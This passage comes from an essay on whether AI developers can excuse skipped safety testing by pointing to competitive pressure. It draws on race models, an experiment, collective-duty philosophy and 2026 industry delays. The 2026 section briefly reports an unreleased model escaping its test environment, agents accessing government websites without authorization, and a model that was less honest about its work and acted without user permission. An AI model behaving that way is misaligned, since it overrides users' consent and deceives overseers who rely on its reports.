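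*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's explanation of why the professor can do everything he ought, even though these two duties sound impossible to fulfill together. If he agreed and wrote the comments, it would no longer be true that he would agree and then fail to write, so he would have no duty to decline. Possibilists can similarly hold that the professor has an unconditional duty to agree and write, and a conditional duty to decline if he is not going to write.

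Both positions are more plausible for a company than the simple actualist one. On both, the two-week plan is the better choice for a board that is going to give in, but the board still ought to have finished the full test. An honest chief executive could defend the plan by saying, "We knew we would not hold out, so we did the next best thing." That is a good reason to prefer the plan to a test that Alder would abandon, but the executive who gives it is also admitting a failure.

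The directors should also ask how much of their future conduct they can determine now. According to a family of views called securitism, what an agent ought to do depends on what they can secure through their present intentions and attitudes. If the professor would put off writing whatever he resolved today, he cannot now secure the comments. But suppose he would fail to write only because his promise was insincere. He could then secure the comments by promising sincerely, and securitists think he ought to. Alder's directors may be unable to trust a resolution they make today, but perhaps they can sign a contract that lets only an outside laboratory end the test. If that would work, they can secure the full test, and their expected weakness is no reason to settle for less.

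So people who take their own weakness seriously may have more to do, not less. Gilabert describes Celeste, a gifted party leader who has good reason to fear that her long time in power will corrupt her. Delia, her likely successor, is less talented but also less likely to become corrupt, and Celeste should consider this when deciding whether to step down. By the same reasoning, directors who expect to give in to investors have a reason to hand the release decision to people who would not.

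Outsiders can plan around people's weakness even when it does not excuse them. Estlund notes that some men cannot stand to be at a business meeting with a woman. Other people may have to take this into account, but the men still have a duty not to discriminate. Likewise, a regulator can write rules on the assumption that boards will give in to their investors without conceding that boards are entitled to do so.

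### Feasible for whom?

Alder's directors can decide whether they give in, but not whether Birch releases. *Making sense of feasibility constraints. An agent-centered account* (2024) calls other people's unwillingness a "Rubber Wall", to distinguish it from laws of nature, limited resources and an agent's own lack of ability. Birch's haste is a rubber wall for Alder but not for Birch. If the two firms are considered together, the haste of both is their own doing.

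The same distinction applies inside a company. If Alder's investors have enough votes to replace the directors, the directors may be unable to guarantee a delay. But the directors and investors together can guarantee one, so the board's inability to do so does not mean that Alder is unable to.

The claim that a joint delay is infeasible is therefore incomplete unless we say for whom. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 5% chance that Birch will go along if Alder alone tries to bring about a joint delay, and a 90% chance of success if both firms try. The scalar test measures the chance of success given an attempt, so a joint delay scores 0.05 for Alder and 0.9 for the two firms together. Alder can truthfully cite the low figure to explain why it did not count on a joint delay, but that figure does not show that the industry was unable to delay.

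Estlund connects the two levels with the principle that a society is able to meet a standard only if its members are able to do what meeting it requires. People's unwillingness to do their part does not show that they are unable to, so it does not show that the society is unable either. Alder and Birch meet this condition because each can test its own model. But the condition is necessary, not sufficient. For example, two people who can each lift one end of a piano may still fail to move it if they have no way of agreeing when to lift.

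Stemplowska raises a problem of this kind for the 90% figure, which assumes that both firms try. Southwood reports her observation that many collective actions appear infeasible because people have no prospect of agreeing to them, even though they could easily carry them out once they agreed. Sometimes the parties cannot resolve a conflict. Southwood's example is an agreement between the United States and China on the use of the South China Sea. In other cases the parties have no way to make decisions together. Everyone alive could bring about world peace by treating each other kindly, but they have no way to adopt this policy as a group. Southwood accepts that both kinds of collective action are infeasible, but adds that many disagreements people consider intractable may not be.

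Alder and Birch probably have no way to make a joint decision before Birch's release in two weeks, so even together they may have been unable to delay these models. But two companies can set up a way to decide together much more easily than all of humanity can, so they may well be able to delay their next models jointly. The lack of a mechanism is a weaker excuse the longer the firms have known that they needed one, and it is a poor excuse if they have already raced through four generations of models without trying to set one up.

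### Whether the two firms can have a duty together

If the two firms can achieve a joint delay together but neither can alone, someone has to owe it. A company can have duties of its own. Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015), in *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations*, argue that individuals and groups that are agents, such as firms, can have the same kinds of obligation. Whether an industry can have duties is less clear, because it has no board to make decisions for it.

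The philosopher Stephanie Collins argues in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) that only moral agents can have duties to act, and that a group is an agent only if it has enough structure. This seems to leave nobody with a duty when a task needs a group and no organized group exists. Collins answers that individuals then have "collectivisation duties" to take steps toward forming a group that can act. Once the group exists, it has the duty to carry out the task.

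Collins later divided groups into three kinds in *Group duties*. Combinations have neither goals nor decision procedures in common, and coalitions share goals but have no procedure for making decisions. Only collectives, which have such a procedure, can bear duties. Gendreau (2020) explains this scheme in *Group Duties*, a review of the book. Collins applies it to strangers on a beach who see a large man drowning. None of them can save him alone, and they have no way of deciding anything as a group, so neither the group nor any one of them has a duty to save him. But the strangers may well have duties to start organizing a rescue.

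On this view, if Alder and Birch have no joint procedure, they have no joint duty to delay. Alder also has no duty to make both firms delay, because it lacks the power to do so. It does have a duty to take steps that could lead to a joint decision, some of which it can take alone, such as proposing talks or saying publicly what it would agree to. If Birch ignores every proposal, Alder may have fulfilled this duty even though no delay results.

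Not everyone accepts that a group needs a procedure before it can have duties. Schwenkenbecher, in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, recalls a trail ride on which a friend had a bad fall, and she and the other rider jumped off their horses. She suggests that what a group's members know matters more for their collective obligations than which of Collins's three kinds the group belongs to. This seems plausible for small groups in which everyone can see what is needed. If Alder and Birch each know that the other worries about the hospitals and would welcome a delay, it would be odd to say they have no joint duty merely because they never set up a committee.

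The disagreement has little effect on what Alder should do next, which is to approach Birch. If the two firms already have a joint duty, this is the first step in doing Alder's part. If they don't, it is the first step in meeting Alder's duty to help create a group that could have one. Even if an industry has a duty, a further argument is needed to establish what each firm owes. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The feasibility of collectives' actions*, distinguishes four general kinds of collective obligation, which pass down to members in different ways.

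Alder can test its own model without other firms, so its duty to do so does not depend on their cooperation. Alder also has a duty to try to organize the industry, but those efforts cannot replace the test. If Birch refused to talk, that would release Alder only from the duty to organize.

### The circular excuse

Suppose a hospital asks Alder and Birch why they did not test. Each answers that it could not wait because the other was about to release. Both may be telling the truth about what they expected, and each firm's haste helped make the other's forecast correct. If the hospital accepted both answers as complete excuses, nobody would be to blame for a danger the two firms could have avoided.

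That result is suspicious but not absurd, since people sometimes cause harm together without anyone being at fault. The two firms' circular answers show only that each expected the other not to test. They do not prove that either firm was guilty or that either was unable to test. Estlund's imagined line of people applies here too. A hundred firms that cite one another have no better excuse for skipping a test than two firms do, although a hundred may find it harder to coordinate.

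Estlund also holds that a society has no excuse for an injustice that results from individuals' inexcusable wrongs. Judging the two firms together therefore requires judging each separately, and it helps to ask what each would have done if the other had been careful. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a firm that only follows its payoffs skips the test whatever its rival does. If Alder is such a firm, it would have skipped the test even if Birch had been careful, so it cannot honestly give Birch's haste as its reason. Alder would then be like someone who blames a fear of heights for not crossing the glass bridge, but would not have crossed a wide stone one either.

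A firm that would have tested if its rival had done so has a better claim, because its rival's conduct did affect its decision. That doesn't settle whether it was entitled to make its own test conditional on its rival's. It also had a reason to tell its rival about the condition. If both firms were willing to test on the same condition and neither said so, each acted on a false belief about what the other would accept, which a phone call might have corrected. The firms would then be to blame partly for not asking.

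The two firms may not be equally to blame. Suppose Alder offers to delay if Birch does, and proposes a way for each to check on the other, but Birch refuses. Alder is not to blame for the lack of a joint delay. It may still be to blame for skipping its own test, depending on how much it would have lost by running it. Birch can no longer say that Alder's haste left it no choice, because Alder had offered to wait.

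## How strong the competitive pressure is

Alder and Birch each skipped a test because each expected to lose too much by waiting. That expectation could be wrong. Formal models of AI races help explain why firms hurry, and one experiment had people compete in a small-scale race. The best evidence about what firms lose by waiting comes from 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models they could have trained or sold sooner.

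### Why more rivals can mean less safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). They imagined teams of differing ability that can each give up some speed for safety. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, a team that cuts safety improves its chance of winning but also encourages the other teams to cut safety.

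*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competitors affects a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. In this model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of the pool into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

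A much simpler model than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose each of n equal firms spends a share x of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total spending on speed. The winner's AGI is safe with probability 1 − x, and if it is unsafe, every firm gets nothing.

Consider a firm that spends 1% more on speed. If it has one rival, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 50.25%, a relative gain of 0.5%. The gain is small because half of the industry's speed was already its own. If it has nine rivals, its chance rises from 10% to about 10.09%, a relative gain of 0.9%. In general the gain is 1 − 1/n percent. The cost is that a safe outcome becomes less likely, by x/(1 − x) percent. Each firm moves resources into speed until the gain and the cost are equal:

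x/(1 − x) = 1 − 1/n, and therefore x = (n − 1)/(2n − 1).

In this simple model, two firms each spend 33% of their resources on speed, three firms each spend 40%, and ten firms each spend 47%. The share spent on speed is also the probability of a catastrophe, so going from two firms to ten raises the risk from a third to almost a half, even though no firm is greedier or more careless by nature.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect a net loss. Dziuda explains why in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*: a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Suppose ten firms with equal chances of winning value a win at 100 and a catastrophe at −100, and the risk of catastrophe is 20%. If one of them, Alder, races, its expected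 result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12. If Alder withdraws and the other nine run the same risk, its expected result is −20. So Alder stays in the race, although it would get 0 if all ten withdrew.

A chief executive in this position could sincerely wish that nobody were racing and still race. But the calculation, like the earlier payoff table, leaves out the hospitals, which face the same 20% risk and have no chance of winning the prize.

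### What the models assume

These results hold only if the reward for coming first is large. If the second firm to reach AGI earned nearly as much as the first, neither would have much reason to hurry. Speed and safety must also compete for the same resources, which is true of a three-month test that delays a release, but less true of work that makes a model both safer and more useful to customers.

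The effect of extra competitors depends especially heavily on the assumptions. Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached the opposite result in a model of his own. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional ones make the players less reckless.

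Economists also disagree about whether a bigger danger would slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it would not, because a catastrophe affects every player's payoff in the same way. It therefore cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting, however bad it is. This seems to hold only if a player's own waiting does not reduce the danger.

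Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach a different answer, because in their model the danger stops growing once both firms stop. Two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Going further raises a firm's profits, but also risks a disaster that would end the profits of both. If its rival has already stopped, a firm does best to stop once

D log π ≤ λ,

where the left side is the proportional rise in profits from a little more development and λ is the risk of disaster that comes with it. To use invented figures, a firm would continue if another month raised its profits by 5% at a 2% risk of disaster, but would stop if the risk were 8%. When the risk is that high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does.

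The outcome then depends on how quickly each firm learns that the other has stopped. If they learn immediately, neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs the profit, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow. If the delay is long enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can vary their speed instead of only stopping. Under some conditions, permanent racing is the only equilibrium, but under others, the threat of a future race gives both firms a reason to go slowly now.

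Some executives describe themselves as in the high-risk case. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, speaking at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If they mean this, the pressure on them comes largely from being unable to rely on one another, and better information could reduce it.

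None of this measures how strong the pressure is in practice. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race through the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common limit on research set at the level best for the three jointly.

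Gan takes the 18 months as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then sets the developers' sensitivity to the contest at whatever level makes them choose that speed. The exercise shows how much developers would have to care about winning to race that fast. The 51-month difference therefore doesn't measure how much they actually care or how strong the competitive pressure is.

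His model is more useful on what slowing down costs the firm that does it. Say a developer cuts the share of its computing power that goes to research from 50% to 25%. In Gan's calibration the new length of the period, T months, follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/25) × (2^(18/12) − 1) ≈ 3.59,

which gives T ≈ 22.1. Halving the research share therefore delays the developer by about four months, not 18. The square root reflects diminishing returns to research computing, and the developer's stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime. A four-month delay would be decisive for a firm whose rival is two weeks behind, but not for one with a year's lead.

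The models also differ on how rivals respond to restraint. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to going slower can expect its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, when one firm adopts the coordinated pace, the others slow only part of the way, so one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. In both models, a careful firm can slow its rivals to some degree rather than simply handing them the lead, but how much it achieves depends on details that nobody has measured.

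### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 rather than 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe.

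From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback rose in proportion to the winner's share of Unsafe moves, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time therefore faced a 30% risk.

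Fernández Domingos and Han analyzed 338 participants, who chose Unsafe about 58% of the time. The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and neither held up. Participants facing a 90% maximum risk were no more careful than those facing 60%, and people's willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices in the race. The results the researchers emphasize come from later, exploratory analyses.

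The clearest of these is that people copied their rivals. In the main regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. (In the type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance, this effect narrowly missed statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.057.)

The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is much weaker. In the fullest version of the analysis, if both players had just chosen Safe, each step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 34%, enough to move a player from a 50% to a 57% chance of choosing Unsafe. The p-value was 0.048, just below the usual cutoff of 0.05. Without players' first-round choices in the analysis, the increase in the odds shrinks to about 27% and the p-value rises to 0.113. The estimates also suggest that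 players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves were more likely to choose it again when they were ahead than when they were behind. So the experiment only weakly supports the idea that fear of falling behind makes people reckless.

It also cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition, because every participant had a rival and there was no group developing alone for comparison. Participants who chose Unsafe risked their own winnings and endangered no one outside the race, whereas Alder risked the safety of hospitals.

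A game for £2 can still show that certain incentives are enough to make ordinary people behave in a certain way, without greedy investors or an unusual appetite for risk, but not how large the effect would be in a company. Higher stakes might strengthen the effect, because a developer can lose billions by falling behind, or weaken it, because a developer has lawyers, regulators and a reputation to consider, and far longer than the two minutes that participants had for each decision. Many participants held back even with little to deter them. In the group with a maximum risk of 10%, 36% of choices were Safe, although always choosing Unsafe was a winning strategy in the researchers' model.

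Evidence from inside companies is thinner. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and concludes that competition weakened the influence of ethical review at all four even though the formal structures remained. Frimpong relied on public documents, coded them alone, and chose companies that faced strong competition and had known controversies. Because the study includes no companies under weaker pressure, it cannot establish that competition was the cause. Its description is plausible, but the study adds little to the case that developers had no choice.

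### What waiting cost in 2026

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, then its most capable, in February 2026. Only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them until June, when Anthropic had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks and made them generally available. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, quotes Amodei's estimate of what Anthropic gave up by waiting: "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

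The estimate is vague, and Anthropic's own chief executive gave it in reply to a critic. But some of the loss is hard to dispute, since Anthropic could not sell its best model to most of its customers for four months. Such a lead also doesn't last. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic had its own reasons for caution, since no company wants to be the one whose model shut down a hospital. The Mythos delay is still the most convincing sacrifice of the year, because Anthropic could have released the model and hoped for the best, as Alder did.

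The company's second delay is harder to assess. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned settings a thief would need to copy it. Nolan (*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. The company is also moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work.

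Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, and one morning's trading is weak evidence of how many customers a company will lose next year because of a delay. Still, investors evidently did not treat a six-week delay as a disaster, which is evidence against any developer's claim that its investors would never tolerate one.

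There are also reasons to think the delay was a small sacrifice. It doesn't change the availability of Anthropic's existing products (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company also had plenty of money to wait, having gone public 11 days earlier after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Reassigning employees may be the larger sacrifice, because Anthropic gives up their work on new models for as long as they stay in their new roles.

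Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Nolan mentions rumors from the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption. The company did not confirm them, and some experts dismissed them as overblown. If they were true, the delay would look less like a free choice and more like a response to an emergency, but so far nothing supports that reading.

Anthropic also announced that after training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the industry, so his company is trying roughly a sixth to a quarter of that. If AI speeds up research as much as developers say, two weeks per model is a real but small setback. The wait is better evidence that Anthropic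 can make pauses routine than that it will accept a large loss.

OpenAI also slowed down, but under more obvious pressure to do so. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models, saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It had just disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorization. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

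OpenAI had planned to launch that model in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls the cancellation a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. The model was better than its predecessors at long tasks and at writing, so OpenAI gave up sales by holding it back. But it was also less honest about what it had done, and sometimes pushed ahead without the user's permission. Many customers would not want such a model, so OpenAI might have lost some of those sales even if it had released it. The training pause is harder to explain as good business, though it came when OpenAI had an embarrassing incident to answer for and executives were about to meet President Trump.

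Lotz notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. It is unclear how much the delays hurt the companies or why they delayed, so the delays don't show that developers will put safety first when doing so would put them far behind competitors. But they do show that a leading developer can wait for some time. Anthropic held back its best model for four months in the first half of the year and still completed its record stock offering in November.

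### Rivals who waited in other fields

Competitors in other fields have also held back. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. Competing laboratories generally complied. The pause lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California recommended that most of the work resume under safety rules. The pause was short and covered only some experiments, and because the biotechnology industry hardly existed yet, the scientists were giving up priority and prestige more than money.

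The race for a Covid-19 vaccine involved far more money. In September 2020 the heads of nine competing companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, pledged to seek approval only after a large final-stage trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. Many people feared that politicians would push a vaccine out before the American election in November. Russia had already approved a vaccine in August without such a trial, but the nine companies still committed to running theirs. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech applied for American authorization on November 20, after they had their results.

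The vaccine makers gave up less by making the pledge than it seems, because American and European regulators were unlikely to approve a vaccine without those results. In most places, no regulator would block an untested AI model. Both cases therefore suggest that rivals can wait when the pause has a clear end and each can expect the others to observe it. They provide less evidence about whether a company can wait alone and indefinitely.

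### How feasible restraint is

Whether a developer can take a precaution depends on the precaution and on the developer's position. The easiest precautions are those that do not delay a product. A developer can tighten its security, report incidents or move engineers to safety work while it keeps selling its existing models. Competition at most makes these measures expensive, and a developer with billions of dollars would very probably manage them if it tried.

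The precautions that are easiest for one firm to take may not be enough, though. At the start of Gan's scenario, developers spend 5% of their computing power on safety research and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. Raising safety spending to 25% at every developer lowers the risk to 53.6% if they continue to race, whereas the common limit on research lowers it to 4.1%. These figures follow from Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show how the easiest precautions could reduce the danger least.

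A developer near the front can delay a release by weeks or a few months. Alder's three-month test is shorter than Anthropic's four-month delay of Mythos. Alder could fairly reply that Anthropic had a lead of several months, while Birch was only two weeks behind, and a firm with a small lead does risk more by waiting. But OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though the Mythos-class models of Anthropic, a close rival, had been on general sale for months.

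A long slowdown by one company is much less likely to succeed, if success includes staying at the front. None of the delays in 2026 comes close to testing this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The two statements are consistent only if "infeasible" refers to the whole industry, because a company that would stop under some conditions is able to stop.

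The factual premise of the excuse therefore holds for some precautions but not others. A developer that slowed down for years on its own would probably lose its lead. But a leading developer could plausibly complete a test that takes two weeks or three months, and a developer that says it can't should explain why its position is so much worse than that of the companies that waited.

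## Constraints that developers helped to create

Alder could argue that its contracts make the three-month test impossible to finish, not just expensive. Suppose that in January it ordered so much computing power that it can pay the April bill only by releasing its new model. If it starts the test instead, it will go bankrupt in week six. But nothing forced Alder to sign in January, and people are less willing to excuse an inability that someone brought on themselves.

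### A promise that Adams could no longer keep

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave the standard example in 1984. At noon, Adams promises to meet Brown at six. At five he goes to see a film instead, knowing that the cinema is 65 minutes from the meeting place. From then on he cannot arrive on time, so if ought implies can, it is no longer true that he ought to meet Brown at six. Sinnott-Armstrong found this hard to accept, because Adams could then escape his promise by choosing to see a film.

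He concluded that the duty survives. In his view, "ought" suggests "can" only because people usually use "you ought to" to give advice, and there is no point in advising someone to do the impossible. The suggestion disappears when people use "ought" to blame someone. Brown, waiting alone at six, can sensibly complain that Adams ought to be there.

On the other reading, Adams's duty lapses, and he is to blame instead for his choice at five, when he could still have set off for the meeting. Vranas reads his own example of a student at the cinema this way.

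Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) tested a similar story, in which Adams misses a lunch either because he chose not to leave in time or because his car broke down. Participants' judgments about what he ought to do did not follow the principle that ought implies can, and depended more on whether he was to blame. This supports Sinnott-Armstrong's reading as an account of how people talk. But someone who agrees that Adams "ought" to be at lunch may mean only that his absence is his own fault, which is also true on the other reading. In *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, Bradley accommodates both intuitions by arguing that the meaning of "ought" shifts with context, so the principle holds in some conversations and fails in others.

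In Alder's case, the two readings differ mainly on when the company wronged the hospitals. If the duty to test survived, Alder wronged them in April by releasing an untested model. If the duty lapsed, Alder wronged them in January by signing a contract that would leave it unable to test. Alder is at fault on both readings, and on both it still had a duty to withhold the model, since even a bankrupt company can do that.

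### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Philosophers call this second way of assigning blame "tracing". A driver may be too drunk to brake in time for a cyclist, but we trace the blame back to when he started drinking with his car keys in his pocket. Tracing usually requires that the earlier act was free and that the later inability was foreseeable. It would not apply if somebody had spiked his drink, or if a new medicine had made him drowsy and nobody knew that it could.

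It also matters whether the person had a good reason for the earlier act. If Adams had missed Brown because he was driving an injured stranger to hospital, he would still have acted freely and foreseen the result, but nobody should blame him.

Foreseeability is the most difficult issue. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), the philosopher Manuel Vargas describes Jeff, who at 15 makes himself into a jerk because jerks seem popular with girls. Decades later, as a manager, he lays people off without noticing how cruel he is being. The teenager could hardly have foreseen those layoffs. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that he did not need to, because he could foresee that a jerk would treat people badly in some way.

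Their reply seems right, and it matters for developers because they rarely foresee the details. In January, Alder could not have foreseen Birch's release date or the flaw involving hospitals. But it knew that models sometimes fail tests and that some failures take months to investigate. It could have kept a cash reserve or asked for a clause postponing payments during a safety investigation. If it considered neither, its inability in April was foreseeable enough.

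### What OpenAI and Anthropic took on

Developers chose many of their constraints, first by deciding to compete. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015, when Google already owned DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a rival in 2021. Both groups acted freely and could see that they were adding a competitor. How much pressure this added is less clear, because models of AI races give different results for the effect of extra rivals. Both groups entered because they thought someone less careful would otherwise lead, and whether that reason was good enough is a separate question.

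Raising money on the promise of growth creates a more direct constraint. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia, which also supply the company with computing power or chips. According to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026), OpenAI was reportedly raising another $11 billion by November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That is about 35 times its expected revenue for the year. Investors who pay such a price expect the company to grow much larger, and will be disappointed if it slows down.

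Anthropic's promises concern the kind of research that is hardest to slow. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the core business plan in the company's October share prospectus is AI that improves AI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals without such AI. If Anthropic later wants to restrict that research, its shareholders can fairly say that they invested in a different plan.

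Computing contracts constrain a developer even more, because a supplier can sue. An amended filing of November 2 put Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). The company must spend $70 billion of that within 12 months (Associated Press, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). A year of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion would come to $68 billion, slightly less than it must spend. Most of its customers can leave at short notice. The company concludes, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" (quoted in Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026).

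OpenAI has signed contracts on a similar scale. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in computing contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic, excluding most leases. It lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's total as non-cancelable, including minimum payments the company owes whether or not it uses the machines. No public document discloses whether OpenAI could cancel the contracts behind $688 billion of its total. OpenAI also raised its planned spending by 2030 from about $600 billion, the figure it gave investors in February 2026, to $856 billion in a July presentation (Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The later figure may include more kinds of spending.

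These sums would make a slowdown of several years very hard to finance, but they are much less of an obstacle to a short one. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand in October, almost twice what it must pay in the next 12 months. The contracts also require payment but not new releases, so a developer can use the machines to test a model or to serve customers with the models it already sells.

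The two conditions for tracing are easy to meet here, because nobody forced the companies to sign and they knew by 2026 that they might want to slow down. AIStockWire identified $245 billion in commitments that Anthropic signed or amended after June. In September Amodei publicly called for a slower pace, but Anthropic's stated commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion in the October filing to $121.3 billion in the one a week later.

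Anthropic had a commercial reason for long contracts. It blames its third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5 billion of short-term computing, which costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year deals, and on a $2 billion charge for matching donations. But a company that signs long contracts to get a lower price gives up some of its freedom to slow down, and should not later describe that constraint as bad luck.

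A stock market listing adds shareholders who watch the price every day. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that Anthropic went public in November and that OpenAI was preparing its own listing by June. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern about AI is probably genuine, but objects that he is "not worried enough to delay going public".

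A company writes most of the terms of its stock listing, and those terms affect how much the listing constrains it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a share class that gives the founders 50.1% of the general vote. A trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the directors. The company must also by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its public purpose. Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot replace the board against the wishes of the founders and the trust. They can still sell their shares, which would hurt employees who own stock and make it harder to raise money. But Anthropic could not excuse itself, as Alder's directors might, by saying that investors would vote the directors out for delaying.

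### How talk of a race can start one

Some constraints consist largely of what people believe about each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm does better by being fast whatever its rival does, so its beliefs about the rival make no difference. But suppose that Alder and Birch would each rather be careful if the other were. Each gets 4 if both are careful, and 3 if it is fast while the other is careful. If the other is fast, a careful firm gets 0 and a fast one gets 1. If Alder thinks that Birch will be careful with probability p, Alder can expect an average of 4p from being careful and 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, from being fast. Alder therefore does better on average by being careful if p is above one half.

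Suppose Alder first thinks there is a 60% chance that Birch will be careful. Being careful is then worth 2.4 to Alder and being fast 2.2, so Alder runs its test. Then a series of speeches about the race convinces Alder that the chance is only 40%. Being careful is now worth 1.6 and being fast 1.8, so Alder skips the test. If Birch heard the same speeches and reasoned the same way, both firms hurry, which makes the speeches correct.

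Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race has its own dangers, separate from those of an actual race. The description can do harm even if nobody is racing yet, because it makes rivals look like enemies and can set off a real race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on their paper, adds that people who think they are in a race come to see ethical considerations as "impediments" to remove.

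The main test case is the supposed race between the United States and China. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of this race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But they warn that China may still feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted.

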